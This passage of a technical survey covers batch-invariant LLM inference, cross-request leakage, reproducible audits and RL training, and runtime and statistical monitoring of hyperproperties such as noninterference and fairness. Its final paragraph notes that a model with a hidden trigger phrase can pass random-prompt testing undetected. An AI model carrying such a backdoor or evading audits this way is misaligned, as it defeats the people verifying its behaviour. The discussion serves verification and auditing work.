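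All 269 leaks came from an operation that converts numbers to 8 bits. It finds the smallest and largest values in the whole batch and divides the range between them into 255 steps. If your values lie between 0 and 1, each step is about 0.004. If another user's request contains a value of 100, each step is about 0.4, and your values of 0.05 and 0.15 both become 0. Küchler and colleagues think this leak would be hard to exploit, but it still violates noninterference. Xin and colleagues warn that some 8-bit floating-point formats break batch invariance for the same reason.

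The checker treats arithmetic as exact, so a model that passes can still give different replies to the same request because of rounding. The deterministic serving methods, Detent and CoRun, control rounding but assume what the checker proves, that each reply is mathematically a function of its own request alone. Observational determinism needs both, and even then other users can affect how long a reply takes.

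### Audits and training

Hatta (2026) argues in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that nobody can audit a very large model by reading it, so auditors must verify that the stated inputs produce the stated outputs. With batch invariance, an auditor who has the same model, hardware, software and settings can rerun a request and compare the outputs bit for bit. Without it, a different reply might mean that the provider had secretly switched models, or only that the server was busier.

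Determinism also helps with reinforcement learning, in which a server generates answers and a separate training program updates the model according to how good they are. The training program recalculates the probability of each token, and rounding differences can make its probabilities differ from the server's. It then trains the model on answers that, in effect, came from a slightly different model.

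Xin and colleagues found that the two programs agreed exactly on only 1.0–47.7% of tokens with standard software, but on all of them with Detent. In a training recipe known to be unstable, the average reward fell from 0.733 to 0.436 over about 200 steps with standard software, but reached 0.843 with Detent. Thinking Machines Lab saw a similar collapse and found that either exact agreement or a standard statistical correction for the mismatch prevented it. Determinism is therefore one of several remedies for unstable training. It also allows a whole training run to be repeated exactly, which LMSYS demonstrated with two runs that produced identical results.

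For agents, batch invariance covers only the model calls. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, note that fixing a seed does not stop a web page or database row from changing between runs. To replay an agent's run exactly, a developer also has to record what its tools returned and what was in its memory.

### The argument for variety

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic CHAOS*, argue that deterministic inference gives a misleading picture of a model. A language model defines a probability distribution over replies, and testing one fixed reply per prompt reveals nothing about the others. They are particularly concerned about rare unsafe replies. If a model gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a test that always takes the most likely token will probably never find it, whereas 300 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one.

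This argument is a good reason to test more than one reply per prompt, but it isn't a reason to reject batch invariance. An evaluator can use 300 different seeds on a batch-invariant server, see the same variety, and then replay any dangerous answer exactly. The variation that batching causes is a poor substitute for random sampling because it mostly affects near-ties between tokens. The 80 texts about Feynman show how the server's load can change a close choice, but they show little about what else the model might have written.

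## Monitoring and sampling when only observed runs are available

Verification requires a model of the system, or at least its code. Customers of a commercial language model have neither, and even its developer cannot verify a network with billions of parameters. But anyone who can use a system can record its runs and compare them.

Such comparisons can reveal leaks that no single run shows. *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) describes one in EDAS, a conference submission system. An author's page listed two papers from a conference that had announced its decisions. In the session column, the accepted paper had "not yet assigned" and the rejected one had a blank. Two papers at another conference were still officially pending, but one had "not yet assigned" in the same column and the other had a blank. By comparing the rows, the author could tell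 which pending paper the chair had accepted.

### Storing runs and comparing them

A sequential monitor receives runs one after another. For a requirement on pairs of runs, such as observational determinism, it works as follows:

1. Before monitoring starts, translate the formula into an automaton that reads two runs side by side and reaches an error state as soon as they violate the requirement.
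2. When a new run begins, start one copy of the automaton for each stored run.
3. After each step of the new run, advance all the copies.
4. If a copy reaches the error state, report the two runs. Otherwise, store the new run and wait for the next.

If a requirement relates two runs, a monitor with 10,000 stored runs has already made about 50 million comparisons and needs 10,000 more for the next run. If the requirement relates three runs, the next run has to be compared with all 50 million pairs. A monitor for a trace property can discard each run after checking it, but for a hyperproperty, any old run may conflict with a new one. Finkbeiner describes monitors that store constraints on future runs instead of the runs themselves.

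*Efficient Monitoring of Hyperproperties using Prefix Trees* (Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) presents RVHyper, a monitor that avoids many of the comparisons between runs. It first analyses the formula to find comparisons it can skip. If all runs must have the same output, for example, it can compare each new run with a single reference run. It also stores runs in a prefix tree, where runs share a path until they first differ. If a hundred stored runs begin with the same 20 steps, the monitor compares those steps with a new run once instead of a hundred times.

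In one test, RVHyper checked noninterference on 2,000 random runs of 50 steps each. The tree reduced the number of comparisons it had to start from 1,999,000, one for each pair of runs, to between 2 and 248, depending on the number of input bits. The time fell from 14.8 to 0.2 seconds with 8-bit inputs, and from 32.6 to 7.6 seconds with 64-bit inputs. The size of the monitored system does not matter, because RVHyper uses only its runs.

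### Monitors for robustness and individual fairness

A prefix tree finds runs that begin identically, but robustness and individual fairness also require comparing inputs that are merely similar. *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) introduces Clemont, a tool that does this by storing every decision a classifier makes. For each new input, it finds all stored inputs within a distance ε and reports those that received a different decision, so that a person can review them. The report does not indicate which of the two decisions was wrong.

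A k-d tree can speed up the search for all stored inputs within a fixed distance of a new input. It repeatedly divides the input space in two, so the search can skip regions that are too far away. This helps most when inputs have few coordinates. For n stored inputs with d coordinates, the search time grows roughly with n^(1 − 1/d). With 10,000 stored inputs, this expression equals 100 for two coordinates but about 6,800 for 24, which is little better than checking every stored input.

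Most such indexes cannot add new points efficiently. Clemont therefore keeps recent inputs in a short list, which it searches in full, and rebuilds the index only when the list reaches a set length. If distance is defined as the largest difference in any coordinate, Clemont can also divide the coordinates among several processors. Two inputs are close only if they are close in every coordinate, so a stored input counts as a match only if every processor finds it.

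Gupta and colleagues tested image classifiers on sequences that included deliberately altered pictures. For each dataset, they chose the worst and the best model from a public robustness benchmark.

| Dataset | Images | Numbers per image | Violation rate, worst model | Violation rate, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20,000 | 3,100 | 95% | 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 | 3,100 | 34% | 32% |
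| ImageNet | 10,000 | 150,500 | 77% | 19% |

(The paper lists these rates, such as 0.948 and 0.196, under a percent sign, but they make sense only as fractions.) Training for robustness helped, but even the best models had many violations. For ImageNet, a search with k-d trees took about 38 seconds per image on one thread and 0.6 seconds on 16, and it needed at least 65 gigabytes of memory.

They also monitored decisions about people, using ordinarily trained networks from two earlier papers on fairness:

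| Dataset | Decisions | Violations, first network | Violations, second network | Time per decision with k-d trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 1,000 | 0.0% | 2.9% | 0.3 ms |
| Adult income | 48,800 | 0.1% | 23.2% | 1.2 ms |
| Compas reoffending | 6,200 | 1.8% | 55.4% | 0.5 ms |

These rates are hard to compare across datasets, because a new person is more likely to have a close neighbour who was treated differently when the monitor has recorded more people or fewer attributes per person. The same classifier could therefore have a higher rate after a year than after a week.

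The violation rates also depend on how similarity is measured. In another test, Gupta and colleagues used a separate AI model to compare images by their content. For most kinds of corruption, the violation rate fell as the corruption became more severe. They suspect that heavily corrupted images no longer counted as similar to the originals, so a different label was no longer a violation.

Monitoring group fairness takes much less storage than monitoring individual fairness, because a monitor can keep a few running statistics and discard the individual decisions. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (2025) takes this approach and leaves individual fairness to separate work.

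### What a finite log can settle

If a log contains runs that together violate a k-safety requirement, the system violates that requirement whatever it does later. A log without such runs doesn't show that the system satisfies the requirement, because the next run may conflict with a stored one. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa, 2025) proves that no finite log can confirm a requirement of the form "for all runs", such as a k-safety requirement, unless every possible system satisfies it.

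A tester who knows that the log contains every possible run can determine whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty. The hiring network from the FairQuant paper has only 60 possible applicants and always treats the same applicant the same way, so 60 runs, one for each applicant, are enough to prove or refute fairness. No log can be complete for a model that accepts any photograph or any text.

A log of observed runs is usually not enough to determine whether a system satisfies generalized noninterference. It cannot show a violation, because required runs missing from the log may still appear later. It also cannot confirm that the requirement holds, because a later run may produce a new output, which would also have to be possible with every secret.

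Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues (2019), in *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties*, prove when this happens for formulas of the form ∀π. ∃π′. G F, where F compares the current states of the two runs. They call a requirement monitorable if any log can be extended to one that settles it. The formula is not monitorable exactly when two conditions hold:

- Some state does not match itself under F. Otherwise every run could serve as its own partner, and every system would satisfy the formula.
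- Every state has some state that would match it. Otherwise a single run that reached a state without a match would refute the formula.

One example is the requirement that for every run, there is another run with the opposite output at every step. Most of the interesting requirements with one quantifier alternation meet both conditions.

One remedy is to give the monitor some knowledge of the system. Stucki and colleagues do this for data minimization, the principle in European data protection law that a program should collect only the data it needs. Suppose a form asks for an applicant's exact age, but the program uses only whether the applicant is over 65. The ages 30 and 40 then always lead to the same result. A monitor cannot prove this from observed runs alone, because the results must match for every combination of the other answers. Their monitor therefore takes candidate pairs of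 values from the observed runs and checks them by analysing the program's code. If the analysis is too imprecise, the monitor gives no verdict.

Chalupa and colleagues let a formula refer to runs constructed by a separate program called a generator. For generalized noninterference, the first two runs come from the log, and the generator searches the program's code for the required third run. They tested this on 30 small programs, with 200 observed runs of each. A monitor that looked for the third run only in the log reported violations in at least seven programs where the generator found every run it needed. These were false alarms, because the missing runs were possible but had not been observed.

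The monitor may raise false alarms if the generator omits runs that the system can produce, and it may miss violations if the generator produces runs that the system cannot. A result of no violation applies only to the pairs in the log.

### Waiting for a pair or creating one

A monitor for observational determinism can find a violation only after two runs with the same low inputs have occurred. If there are a million equally likely low inputs, it takes about 1,200 runs to have an even chance of a repeat. Two users will almost never send an assistant the same long prompt.

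A tester who can rerun the system can take one run, change only the input that should not affect the result, and run it again to compare the results, instead of waiting for a comparable run to occur. The tester might change an applicant's sex to test fairness, or the secret in an assistant's mailbox to test confidentiality. NOMOS tests machine-learning models this way, and privacy audits apply the same idea to training data.

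Choosing inputs deliberately can reveal a dependency in far fewer runs than random sampling. One of RVHyper's test cases is a three-bit counter with "increase" and "decrease" inputs and an overflow signal. RVHyper needed 1,636 random runs on average to detect that the "increase" input affects the overflow signal. Two chosen runs of eight steps each would have been enough, one with "increase" on at every step and one with it always off, keeping "decrease" off in both.

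Chalupa and colleagues measured how much reruns help a monitor detect leaks, using a simulated robot with a secret destination. The robot's public input is a list of areas to pass through, and an observer sees which area it is in. When the monitor could rerun the robot with the same public input, it typically detected a leak after one or two observed runs. Without reruns, it often needed hundreds of observed runs, sometimes found no leak in 2,048, and never found one when the lists had ten areas.

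Secure multi-execution makes such reruns part of normal operation. In one version, the system runs a second copy of the program with dummy values in place of the secrets and compares the two copies' public outputs.

Creating pairs of runs is difficult for two reasons. An agent that pays invoices must not pay them twice, so the tester needs a copy of its environment in which actions have no real effect. The changed input may also be unrealistic, for example if an applicant's sex changes but everything related to it stays the same. A monitor avoids unrealistic inputs because both of the inputs it compares occurred in practice.

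Randomness complicates both methods. If a model samples its replies, two replies to the same request may differ by chance, so the tester has to repeat each run many times and compare how often each reply occurs.

### How many samples are enough

Statistical checking estimates how often a requirement is violated, rather than whether it is ever violated. For example, a tester can estimate the share of applicants whose decision depends on sex by drawing applicants at random, changing the sex recorded for each one and counting how many decisions change.

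Hoeffding's inequality gives a sufficient number of samples. If each result lies between a and b, the average of N independent samples is within ε of the true average with probability at least 1 − δ when

N ≥ (b − a)² · ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a share, a = 0 and b = 1. Estimating it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 18,445 applicants. Raising the confidence to 99.9% roughly doubles that number, and reducing the error to a tenth of a point multiplies it by 100. The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the number of possible applicants. But the applicants must come from the population of interest, and a small estimated share does not prove that no decision depends on sex.

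Some requirements concern the worst case rather than the average. Ahmadian and Torfah (2026), in *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties*, introduce a logic in which averages, maxima and minima over runs replace "for all" and "there is". They can also be nested. For example, the security of a password system against a single guess is

```
MAX π₁. E π₂. match(π₁, π₂)
```

Here π₁ supplies the attacker's guess and π₂ supplies a random user's password. E averages over users, which gives the probability that a particular guess is right. MAX takes the highest such probability over all guesses, and the tester checks whether it is below an acceptable limit.

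The largest value in a sample usually underestimates the true maximum. Ahmadian and Torfah therefore use extreme value theory, which estimates where a distribution ends from the shape of its tail. Their tool, SVHyper, keeps only the values above a high threshold u, for example the top 5% of values, and fits a standard curve with scale σ and shape ξ to the amounts by which they exceed u. If ξ is negative, the estimated maximum is u − σ/ξ. For example, if u = 10, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.5, the estimate is 12. The tool draws more samples until the estimate is precise enough.

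Nesting requires many samples because every guess needs its own average, and all the averages must be accurate at once. The tool divides the permitted error and the permitted risk of failure among them. For a list of 10,000 passwords, an error of 0.02 and 95% confidence, it used about 17 million samples. By the paper's formulas, that corresponds to 300 guesses, each compared with 51,000 to 62,000 random passwords.

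| System | Samples | Time | Permitted error | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ passwords | 17 million | 142 s | 0.02 | 0.188 | 0.185 |
| 10¹² passwords | 37 million | 322 s | 0.02 | 0.052 | 0.050 |
| Chip with 4-bit register | 640,000 | 2 s | 4 mV | 7.2 mV | 7 mV |
| Chip with 16-bit register | 341 million | 1,364 s | 4 mV | 21.2 mV | 22 mV |

The chip examples measure how much a secret key affects a simulated chip's power consumption, in millivolts.

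All these systems are fast simulations. At one second per reply, collecting 17 million replies from a language model one after another would take more than six months. A test of a single average, with 18,445 replies, would take about five hours.

The guarantee for a maximum also assumes that the largest values continue the pattern of the values just below them. A model with a hidden trigger, such as one that behaves normally unless a prompt contains a particular phrase, breaks this assumption. Random prompts will almost certainly miss the phrase, and the ordinary results will show no sign of it.
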